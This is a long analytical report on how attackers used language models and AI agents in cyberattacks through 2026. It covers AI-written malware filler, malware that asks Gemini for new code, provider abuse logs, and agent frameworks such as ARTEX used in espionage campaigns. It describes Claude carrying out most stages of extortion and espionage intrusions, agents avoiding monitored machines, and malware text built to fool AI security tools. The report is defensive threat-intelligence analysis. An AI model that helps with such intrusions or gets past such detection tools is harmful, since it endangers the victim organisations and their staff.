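A model can disguise malware simply by surrounding it with code that does nothing. Attackers have used two malware families that contain such filler, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) links both to intrusions against Ukrainian organisations by groups with suspected ties to Russia.

CANFAIL contains blocks of unused code, with comments labeling them as unused. Google infers that the attackers asked a model for a lot of inert code and left the model's comments in place. LONGSTREAM, a small program that downloads other malware, contains coherent but inactive code for unrelated administrative tasks. Its code also includes 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which are harmless and make the program look like ordinary office software.

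An analyst reading the file must check that each block is harmless before ignoring it. As an invented example, suppose a script has 100 lines that matter and 900 lines of filler, and the analyst reads ten lines a minute. Reading the script takes 100 minutes instead of ten, while adding the filler takes the attacker almost no effort. Filler may also hamper AI analysis, since Kim and colleagues found that models extracted indicators less well from longer scripts.

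However, analysts can see from CANFAIL's comments which parts of the code to skip. Few legitimate programs need to check for daylight saving time 32 times, so defenders can search for that repetition as they would for any other code pattern. A sandbox can still record LONGSTREAM contacting a server and downloading something.

The phishing attachment that Microsoft reported used a similar disguise. It contained an invisible business dashboard as a decoy and hid its real instructions among business terms. Microsoft says its email filter blocked the campaign using signals that did not depend on who had written the code, such as emails that appeared to come from their own recipients and an attachment that led to a domain Microsoft already associated with phishing. This fits the argument Hutchins and colleagues made in 2011 that better disguise does not help attackers who reuse their infrastructure.

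The campaign was small, though, and Microsoft was describing a success of its own product. Companies rarely publish such detailed accounts of the emails their filters miss.

### Malware that requests new code while it runs

Unlike CANFAIL, whose filler stays the same once the attackers have sent the file, PROMPTFLUX was meant to keep changing after it reached a victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that samples found in June 2025 could request new code from Google's Gemini model to help them avoid antivirus software. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. This would make it metamorphic, like some malware that predates language models, except that an outside service would do the rewriting.

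PROMPTFLUX was an experiment, and Google found no sign that it could compromise a victim's computer or network. Its developers had disabled the function for updating itself. With that function enabled, 100 infected computers would in principle produce 2,400 versions a day, each with its own fingerprint.

Rewriting malware on a victim's computer is also riskier than rewriting it in advance. In the *LLMalMorph* tests, an expert had to repair many of the AI-written variants by hand. Nobody can make those repairs when the program is running unattended, so one bad rewrite could permanently disable a copy. If 95% of rewrites worked, only 29% of copies would still work after a day of hourly rewrites. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but even at 99%, about a fifth of copies would fail every day.

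HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, used Gemini to write its next stage but did not change its own code. That stage ran in memory, without being saved to disk, and downloaded and started another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks one person or a small group was still testing the idea, because the samples differed only slightly, a single user had submitted them to VirusTotal, and other signs suggested limited skill.

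Malware of this type can leave an analyst without the most important evidence. Veldhoek's security firm might recover HONESTCUE from the bookkeeper's laptop but not the code that Gemini sent it, and repeating the request later might produce different code. The requests also looked like ordinary programming questions, so the AI company could not easily recognise any single one as malicious.

But malware that depends on an outside model exposes the attacker in new ways. Both programs carried the fixed wording of their requests, which gives defenders a pattern to search for. They also had to contact an AI service, which is odd for a program with no obvious reason to do so. PROMPTFLUX also contained the access key for its Gemini account. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program, which could cut off every copy that relied on them. Older self-changing malware carried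 its own disguise routine, so it didn't have this weakness.

Attackers had already used other malware in real operations that queries a model. APT28, a Russian state hacking group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware queried an open-weight model on a public hosting service for commands to collect documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists five kinds of malware with new AI features from 2025, three of which attackers had used in operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contained text intended to get it past AI security tools, the kind of attack *When Binaries Talk Back* examines. PROMPTFLUX, the only one of the five meant to rewrite itself, was not among the three.

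### Disposable variants in uncommon languages

An attacker can also have a model write many different programs in advance and use each one only briefly. The best-documented case is a campaign against the Indian government and its embassies. In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender attribute the campaign with medium confidence to APT36, a Pakistan-based group. They call the programs "vibeware", after "vibe coding", which means telling a model what a program should do and accepting its code more or less as written.

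APT36 produced new malware variants almost daily, some of them in rarely used programming languages such as Nim, Zig and Crystal. Most of the victims Bitdefender identified had several of these programs on their computers at once, written in different languages and using different ways to contact the attackers. Many of the programs received commands through legitimate services such as Slack, Discord and Google Sheets. Bitdefender calls this strategy of trying to exhaust defenders with volume "Distributed Denial of Detection".

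Bitdefender considers the evidence of AI assistance conclusive. Project data pointed to code editors with built-in AI, and the finished programs' messages contained emojis, which are common in the output of many models. The editor data is good evidence that the developers used AI, but it doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. Other traces in the same malware deserve suspicion. For example, a developer's folder path contained a common Indian name, which Bitdefender thinks somebody probably put there to mislead investigators.

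The uncommon languages slow analysts down because many detection and analysis tools are designed for more popular ones. Slack and Google Sheets are harder for defenders to block than a server that belongs to the attackers, because an office may use them every day.

Having several programs on one computer is less clearly an advantage. If there are three, and defenders have a 70% chance of detecting each one independently, they will find all three only 34% of the time, so the attacker usually keeps a way in. But they will find at least one 97% of the time, compared with 70% if there were only one. The extra programs help the attacker if Veldhoek's security firm deletes only the program that set off the alarm, but they mostly help the firm if it wipes the laptop.

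The variants were also more alike than one would expect from their different languages. ZigShell, for example, was almost a direct translation of CrystalShell from Crystal into Zig, with nearly the same command format. An analyst who understood one would need much less time to understand the other. This resembles the "wide but shallow" variety that Hortea and colleagues found in their experiment.

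Many of the programs were also badly made. One was supposed to steal passwords from browsers, but its developers never filled in the address to send them to. CrystalShell's check for whether an infected computer was still online always reported that it was, because running the check reset the timer it was meant to read. The attackers still broke into systems and searched them by hand. Bitdefender could see some of their commands, including typing errors, in the Slack and Discord channels the attackers used.

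Schipor and colleagues call the change a "technical regression". APT36 used to rely on mature, ready-made attack tools, and it kept some as a backup in case the new programs failed. Bitdefender argues that using uncommon languages mainly defeats tools that look for known code, a method modern security software has moved beyond. A program in any language becomes visible when it tampers with another program or contacts a cloud service. But Bitdefender also warns against underestimating the campaign and says that many security products lack established behavioural rules for Crystal and Zig.

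The optimistic part of this verdict applies best to organisations with good behavioural monitoring, which Bitdefender sells. Although the quality of APT36's tools had fallen, the campaign was active, and its operators collected sensitive files and copied them to their own cloud storage.

The poor quality of APT36's malware probably reflects how the group used AI more than what AI could do at the time. Its operators began sending commands through CrystalShell and ZigShell on December 8, 2025, four days after the date of the test file showing that VoidLink worked. VoidLink's developer had given the AI agent detailed specifications and had it test its work at each stage. APT36 could presumably have done the same, so defenders can't assume that vibeware will stay this bad.

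### A model that chooses actions on a phone

In February 2026, the security company ESET described PROMPTSPY as the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running. Its main purpose is to let attackers see and control a victim's phone remotely. It uses the Gemini model to keep the malicious app from being closed. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with the next tap or swipe. The steps needed differ between phones, so a fixed script would often fail.

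ESET treated this as a small part of PROMPTSPY, with a fixed model and fixed instructions. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that the program supplied the goal separately from the main instructions, and concluded that the developers probably meant the model to do other tasks too. This design doesn't show how attackers have used the program. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any of its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept, though a website that had apparently distributed it suggested that the targets were in Argentina. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store and disabled the resources behind it.

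### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In its May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Criminals working together had planned to use it against many targets at once.

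Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The script was full of explanatory comments and had detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also gave the flaw a made-up score on the standard scale for software flaw severity.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. Google's case for AI discovery depends partly on the type of flaw. The tool's developers had built in an assumption about when to trust a user that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Conventional scanners look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, and this code ran without obvious errors. Finding the flaw required understanding what the developers had intended,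 which Google says the leading models are increasingly able to do. But people also find such flaws by reading code, so the type of flaw makes AI discovery plausible without proving it.

Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the operation, and says that this "may have prevented" the criminals from using the exploit. There is therefore no record of victims to show how much damage it could have done. The exploit also required a valid username and password. If Veldhoek used this tool and its administrator had typed a password into a fake login page, the exploit would have let the attacker bypass the second check.

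Attackers often don't need a zero-day. In November, Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* that Google had found an AI agent attacking flaws that already had fixes.

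## What AI companies' logs and criminal forums show

Analysts who recover a malicious file have to infer whether a model helped to write it. The company that runs the model may have a direct record in its logs of what users asked and what the model answered. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish reports on attackers who misuse AI. These reports cover plans and failed attempts as well as successes, so they are some of the best public evidence of what real attackers want from AI. Criminal forums, where attackers trade tools and stolen data, provide a different kind of evidence.

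### What a provider can see

Veldhoek's attackers might ask Google's Gemini who works in the finance department, get Anthropic's Claude to fix their malware, and write the email to the bookkeeper with an open-weight model on their own computer. Google would see a question about a pump company, which a salesperson might also ask, and Anthropic would see some code. Neither company would see the email or be able to tell from its logs whether the bookkeeper clicked.

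Logs also record which account sent each request and when. If someone uses one account to ask about a company's staff on Monday and its login software on Tuesday, the two questions together are more suspicious than either alone. But some attackers are harder to recognise because they misstate their purpose or use resold access.

AI companies' logs sometimes contain indicators that analysts would otherwise extract by reverse engineering malware. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian state group, Temp.Zagros, that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used both to disrupt the campaign. Obfuscating the finished malware would not have hidden these details from Google, because the group had already given Gemini the readable code.

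Counting an attacker's requests to an AI model can exaggerate how much help the attacker got, because the model may refuse some of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week for research and fixing code, but that Gemini refused to help it build tools that broke Google's rules.

### Research on staff, suppliers and equipment

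Reconnaissance appears in all of these reports. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had asked models to map the staff of departments at large companies, especially finance, human resources and internal security. The attackers had also asked which outside firms those companies dealt with. For Veldhoek, the answers might include the bookkeeper's name, the manager the bookkeeper takes instructions from, and a supplier whose invoice would look normal.

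One attacker used AI to try to identify the exact make and model of an important target's computer, and asked for photos of the person using it. Google says attackers often gather such details before developing an exploit for a particular device. It doesn't say whether the AI found the right computer or whether an attack followed.

Google's February report connects two groups' requests to later attacks. UNC6418, which Google has not linked to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group that compiled information on people in Pakistan and elsewhere. It later targeted similar people in Pakistan, but Google did not see it attack the ones it had researched. A group with an interest in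 Pakistan might have chosen such targets anyway.

Even the first case doesn't show how much AI helped. UNC6418 could have found at least some of the addresses with a search engine, and Google doesn't report how many recipients fell for the emails. In the German phishing experiment, a researcher needed only five minutes to read about each target, so the time saved matters mainly to attackers with many targets.

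Other groups used models to decide how to approach a target. APT42, an Iranian state group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. The group also researched possible business partners to have a believable reason to write. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, looked up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. These uses fit the finding by Francia and colleagues that details help when they match the recipient's working life.

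SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that in September APT42 was still using AI to look up addresses and translate, while a Chinese group was using language models to profile important targets and to draft and translate lures.

Language models also help attackers keep a deception going. One North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish and requests to reschedule meetings. Google's February report describes attackers using models to build trust over many messages before sending anything harmful. This would have been expensive before language models, because someone fluent in the target's language had to answer every reply. The phishing experiments tested only single emails or a few separate ones, so they didn't measure how well such conversations work.

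APT42 also tried to build an agent that could answer questions in ordinary language by searching databases of sensitive personal information. The group wanted to link phone numbers to their owners, track people's travel and list people with something in common. Google disabled the accounts involved. If such a tool worked, attackers would no longer depend on what targets had made public, and could research private people like Veldhoek's bookkeeper much more easily.

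### Requests about known flaws

The clearest example of large-scale use in Google's May report is APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse different known flaws and check whether published demonstration exploits worked. Google says this gave the group more exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

If the group sent 3,000 requests and each replaced ten minutes of an expert's time, it would have saved 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Google doesn't say how many working exploits the requests produced, and AI can produce many useless ones. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the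 first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

An attacker needs only one exploit that works, though. Veldhoek's forgotten login server probably has flaws that became public years ago, and a group with more exploits for old flaws is more likely to have one that works on it.

APT45's use was atypical. Google says in the same report that attackers most commonly used language models for research and solving technical problems, as other people do.

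### How Google's descriptions changed in a year

Google's language grew more dramatic between November 2025 and November 2026, although not steadily. In its first report of the period, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" because some malware had begun to query models while running. In February, it called language models "essential tools" for state hackers but had seen no "breakthrough capabilities". By May, it was describing "industrial-scale" use. In September, it reported that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*. In the title of its November 16 report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers' use of agents "Crosses a Significant Threshold". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes an accompanying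 statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

Some of this change is only in the wording. The summary of the November 2025 report says that attackers no longer use AI just to be more productive, but the report itself likens several state groups' activities to the productivity gains Google had found that January. The phrase "industrial-scale" is also hard to interpret, because the May report doesn't say how many malicious accounts Google found or how much they used Gemini. The phrase could mean that use had doubled since February or grown tenfold.

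Attackers have gone from showing interest in AI agents to using them to steal data. In February, Google said attackers were interested in agents, but it had not yet seen evidence of them in real attacks. In May, it reported that a suspected Chinese group had used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. By September, a criminal had used agents to collect thousands of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In November, Google reported a system that studied newly published fixes, wrote exploits for the flaws they revealed and ran them automatically.

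But Google's reports may misdate this change, because they depend on what Google can see. Anthropic had already reported an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which an agent carried out much of the work. The attackers used Claude, so the campaign would not have appeared in Gemini's logs. Google's researchers found the exploit-writing system on an exposed server rather than in its logs, so the timing of Google's report depended partly on an attacker's carelessness.

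The November report also doesn't overturn the main limit Google described in September, when it had not seen attackers use fully automated systems to discover and exploit zero-days in real targets, according to CyberInsider. The system reported in November started from fixes that software makers had already published. A fix shows roughly where the flaw was, which makes it much easier to find than a flaw nobody knows about. The "threshold" in November therefore referred to how little human help the attack needed, not how difficult it was.

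Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly said that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", as Matthews reports. Rodriguez and colleagues would call this mainly throughput uplift. It is still dangerous for a company like Veldhoek, which might take weeks to install a fix that an agent can turn into an exploit almost immediately.

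In February, Google had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts". But by November it was calling attackers' adoption of agentic frameworks a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Google's evidence supports the claim about speed better than any claim about what the attacks achieved. The exposed server held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system broke into.

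Google also predicted that simple attacks with little or no human involvement could appear within three months and more complex ones within six, according to InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on BleepingComputer's reporting. Such attacks have already occurred, so the forecast makes more sense if Google meant that they would become common.

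### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic has published actual counts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to classify what each account had used Claude for. These are some of the results:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
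|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to another in a network | 6.5% |

Almost two-thirds of these accounts were used to ask for help disguising malware, so this is a common use of AI among attackers who build tools with it. The figures don't show how well the disguises worked or whether the malware still ran afterward.

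These results seem to conflict with Google's statement that research and troubleshooting are the most common uses, probably mostly because the two companies examined different accounts. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, out of a larger number that Anthropic had banned. Somebody who only asked about Veldhoek's finance department would probably not have been banned. Also, 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, a programming tool, so we would expect many to have written malware. The table counts accounts that did something at least once, so it doesn't show what they did most often.

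Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. An account that got Claude to write working malware can therefore score highly even if Anthropic knows of no victim. The researchers say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

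Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. In a hypothetical example, Claude has 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk malicious users in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 10% of both groups in the first half, 100 of the 300 accounts it finds are higher-risk, or 33%. If it catches 10% of the low-risk users but 25% of the higher-risk users in the second half, 250 of the 450 accounts are higher-risk, or 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

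The requests changed less than the scores. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests to develop tools fell by 12% and phishing requests by 8.6%, while requests to find accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9%. These changes suggest a modest shift towards work inside victims' networks. A modest shift can still greatly increase the share of accounts above a cut-off if many were just below it. Attackers' behaviour probably became more dangerous, but the increase in that share from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of how much.

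Accounts that used Claude to move through a network scored about ten points higher than the others. Only 54 accounts did this, perhaps because few attackers wanted such help in 2025 or because Claude often refused. Attackers may also have preferred a private model once they were inside a victim's network, in which case Anthropic's logs would not include some of the most serious use.

### The companies' commercial interests

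Google sells both AI models and protection against people who misuse them. On the same day as its November report, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its Google AI Threat Defense product. SecurityWeek describes the company as "straddling both sides" of the conflict.

AI companies can have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down attackers' use of their models. An alarming report may help Google sell security products, but Google also has a reason to play down what attackers achieved with Gemini. Anthropic likewise presents its findings alongside the new safeguards it built in response. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' claims because the logs are private.

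Findings that don't suit a company's interests deserve more trust. Google's statement in February that it had seen no breakthroughs gave people little reason to buy new defences, and Anthropic doesn't obviously benefit from telling customers that a growing share of the attackers it caught were dangerous. The specific events in these reports are also more reliable than the general descriptions. Other investigators may be able to confirm that a group attacked certain email accounts, but they can't check whether use is "industrial-scale" unless that term is defined.

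### What criminals advertise to each other

Forums could provide a check on AI companies' logs, although security companies do much of the monitoring. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), for example, draws on a team that monitors forums in several languages, but Sophos also sells protection against attacks. Google, one of those AI companies, tracks English- and Russian-language forums itself.

Google reported in November 2025 that the criminal market for AI tools had matured that year. Sellers offered help with writing malware, researching targets, finding known flaws and creating fake images, and they advertised almost every notable tool as able to support phishing. They priced the tools much like ordinary software, often offering a free version with advertisements and charging for extra features such as image generation.

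Advertisements show what sellers think people will buy, but they don't establish what a product can do. The sellers of one toolkit, Xanthorox, described it as a custom AI that ran privately and could create malware and ransomware on its own. Google found that Xanthorox relied on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Buyers who thought their requests were private were therefore sending them to companies that could log them.

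Google concluded in February that criminals struggled to develop their own AI models and relied on established ones instead. A weak market for specially built criminal AI therefore doesn't mean that criminals avoid AI. A criminal who can get a good phishing email from an ordinary chatbot has little reason to buy a worse model on a forum, or to tell anyone about using the chatbot.

This is one reason forum research can find slower adoption than company reports do, even when both are accurate. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 members use a chatbot for their crimes, 50 write about AI and five buy a criminal AI tool. The true adoption rate is 30%, but a researcher who reads the posts will find that 5% of members discuss AI, and one who studies sales will find that 0.5% buy a criminal AI tool. The chatbot's provider sees only the 300 users, so everyone in its logs has adopted AI.

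The two sources also cover different people. State hackers appear often in Google's reports but have little reason to ask for advice on a public forum. Forums attract beginners, whose questions may be weak evidence of what experienced gangs do. Forum posts can also exaggerate adoption, since sellers want customers to think everyone else already uses their tools.

Much of the disagreement also depends on what counts as adoption. Hultquist said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro. This is plausible if using AI includes asking a chatbot to correct an email, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement. Even if it is true, most criminals could still be working much as they did before.

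### The market in stolen AI access

Criminals also trade access to ordinary commercial models. In February, Google described a thriving black market in stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. By May, it had seen attackers combining accounts with different AI companies and sharing the costs.

AI bills on hijacked cloud accounts have reached $100,000 a day, and criminals resell the stolen access, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes*. That sum would pay for almost 1,200 of AISI's $85 test runs with Claude Opus. Estimates of what AI costs attackers may therefore be too high for those who use stolen access.

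Prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Growing demand from attackers could explain the increase, but so could a fall in supply, for instance if AI companies have become better at shutting down stolen accounts. Some buyers may not be attackers and may only want cheaper access to a model, or access to one that is unavailable in their country.

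Shared access also makes the companies' figures harder to interpret. If 50 attackers and 950 other people use the same 20 accounts through a reseller, a provider that bans all 20 can't easily tell how many attackers it has stopped. A single attacker may also go through 20 accounts as the provider bans them one by one. Anthropic's 832 accounts could therefore represent more or fewer than 832 attackers.

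A stolen account can also draw the wrong person into an investigation. If attackers stole Veldhoek's API key and used it to research the water utility, the AI company's logs would at first point to Veldhoek.

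## Investigated intrusions in which AI did part of the work

AI companies can see in their logs what attackers asked for, but seldom what happened to the target. Investigators of an intrusion can sometimes find out both. Ideally, they establish which steps AI carried out, what people decided, how many organisations the attackers targeted, how many they got into and how long it took, but public reports rarely include all of this.

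### Anthropic's cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms in a campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped with most stages, from researching targets and breaking in to writing the ransom notes. It also went through the stolen files, including financial records, and suggested how much to demand. Instead of encrypting the data, the criminal threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

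The criminal ran the campaign and gave Claude general instructions, but left some decisions to it, such as which files to take. Carlini and colleagues had argued that language models would make it practical to read through each victim's files, and a few months later this criminal was using one to do that. A demand for $500,000 doesn't show how much any victim paid.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a second case, which it attributed to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude looked for ways in, exploited flaws, moved between machines and analysed the data it found.

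Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. They approved the move from research to attack, the use of stolen login details and the choice of data to take. If that means six decisions per target at 20 minutes each, 30 targets would need 60 hours of human work. The 80–90% figure measures how much work people handed over to Claude, so it can't be used to judge how well the attack would have gone without them.

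Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont and others objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so defenders could not search their own networks for the same attackers, and outsiders could not check the link to China or the figure of 80–90%. The group had mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools, so there may have been few distinctive traces to share, but the report was still hard to check without them.

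Palo Alto Networks nevertheless concluded in *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare". A handful of break-ins that only one company had seen was weak evidence for such a broad claim. The critics were right about the evidence, but reports from other companies in 2026 make Anthropic's account of how people and agents divided the work much more believable.

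### A credential theft prepared in six hours

Google's researchers investigated a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a criminal prepared a large operation in less than a working day. CyberInsider reports that the criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected login details and dealt with errors. The criminal set the goal and supplied the agents' instructions, but did not have to supervise them continuously.

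Building and launching the operation took less than six hours, though the theft itself may have gone on for longer. The operation eventually yielded thousands of login details belonging to other organisations and people. That figure is not the number of break-ins, since some of the details may have expired and several may open the same account.

Google's researchers said the case mattered because the agents had combined existing techniques so quickly and independently. They also found an exposed server running another agent system, Recon, which had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets.

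### The release and misuse of ARTEX

In Anthropic's cases and Google's, the attackers built their own system around a coding assistant. Others used ready-made frameworks for carrying out attacks with AI agents. Some of these, such as HexStrike, had been available since at least 2025. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released another, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX takes a goal in ordinary language and works with whichever language model the user connects.

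The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse. Attackers had been using it since at least August, according to an FBI alert of November 13 reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Withdrawing it achieved little because other people had already copied and adapted the code, and a commercial version was available. Researchers later found thousands of ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some belonged to legitimate testers.

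The FBI says attackers can connect ARTEX to Claude or OpenAI's models, but that the attackers' systems examined so far mostly used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models were capable enough and did not noticeably refuse requests presented as security testing.

South Korean financial institutions were among the first known victims. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a targeted campaign in which attackers, whom the company could not identify, stole data. The FBI says the attackers wanted money and took personal information on about 67,000 people.

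### Storm-0940 and the customers of ConnectWise

Two weeks after CrowdStrike's report, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed a larger operation to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group had attacked ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers. The group took control of the identities that a ConnectWise backup application used to sign in to customers' systems. If Veldhoek Pumps' IT firm had used that application, the attackers could have tried to enter Veldhoek's cloud accounts without emailing the bookkeeper.

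Storm-0940's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that a cloud service gives its customers. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes the group as using ARTEX to "reach" these tenants, which a reader could mistake for 2,250 break-ins. Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations" (Greig, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, 2026).

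The agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, according to *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026). At that rate, they could try each of the 2,250 tenants once in 47 seconds. This speed is less remarkable than the other figures in the case, because ordinary software could try passwords quickly long before language models existed.

How quickly the attackers gained privileged access is better evidence of what the agents added. In several attacks, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to controlling important parts of its cloud systems in under three hours. A person or software had to examine each organisation's systems and choose the next step, which scripts used to do badly.

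Even so, the three hours come from the fastest attacks, and skilled intruders sometimes moved that quickly without AI. A proper measure of how much ARTEX helped would compare Storm-0940's typical times before and after the group adopted it. The group has been active since 2021 and was guessing passwords and exploiting internet-facing software before it used ARTEX, so Microsoft may have the records to make this comparison.

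### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

CrowdStrike could describe its next case in more detail because it recovered the agents' transcripts from the server the attackers used to control ARTEX. The attackers had mistakenly left that server open to outsiders at times. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, a China-based group that has also been active since 2021.

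In the 11 days from October 17, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. The group also targeted 19 US organisations, including drug and semiconductor companies, in a single operation.

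*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a person directing a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they had learned, tried another route when blocked and avoided computers with security monitoring. The person still decided where the agents should go but did not have to type individual commands.

CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations. At 12 or more others, the agents guessed passwords and searched for login details, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). With more than 200 targets, nine break-ins is a success rate of slightly under 4.5%, though the true rate could be higher because CrowdStrike may not have seen every break-in. A careful human team that broke into five of 15 chosen targets would have a far higher success rate but fewer victims.

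The agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, about 37 times as many as a person would, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). The intrusions didn't necessarily go 37 times faster, because the agents may have needed more commands than an expert to do the same thing. If they needed ten times as many, they would be less than four times as fast.

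In one intrusion, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. Those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the $1.19 per 100 million that AISI paid for test runs, and about $1,190 with Claude Opus, at $85 per 100 million. A state that wants to read a foreign ministry's files could easily afford either.

KIberblick says ARTEX probably served to gain more access in less time, not to carry out a new mission. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cited a government or victim confirming the findings. The transcripts are still much better evidence than an analyst's impression that an attack was automated.

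It is also unclear how separate these Chinese campaigns were. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda have been active since the same year, adopted the same tool and attacked some of the same industries. Security companies often give the same group different names. IntelFusions says that Storm-0940 has no known aliases, but the victims reported by the two companies may overlap, so adding up their totals could count some organisations twice.

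Attackers reportedly also used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October, as Martin mentions. Knowing which tool they used isn't enough to determine how much of the work its agents did, so this case is better evidence of the victims' prominence than of the framework's power.

### Three attackers in Japan

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, also examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. These attackers had used AI to very different degrees. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings.

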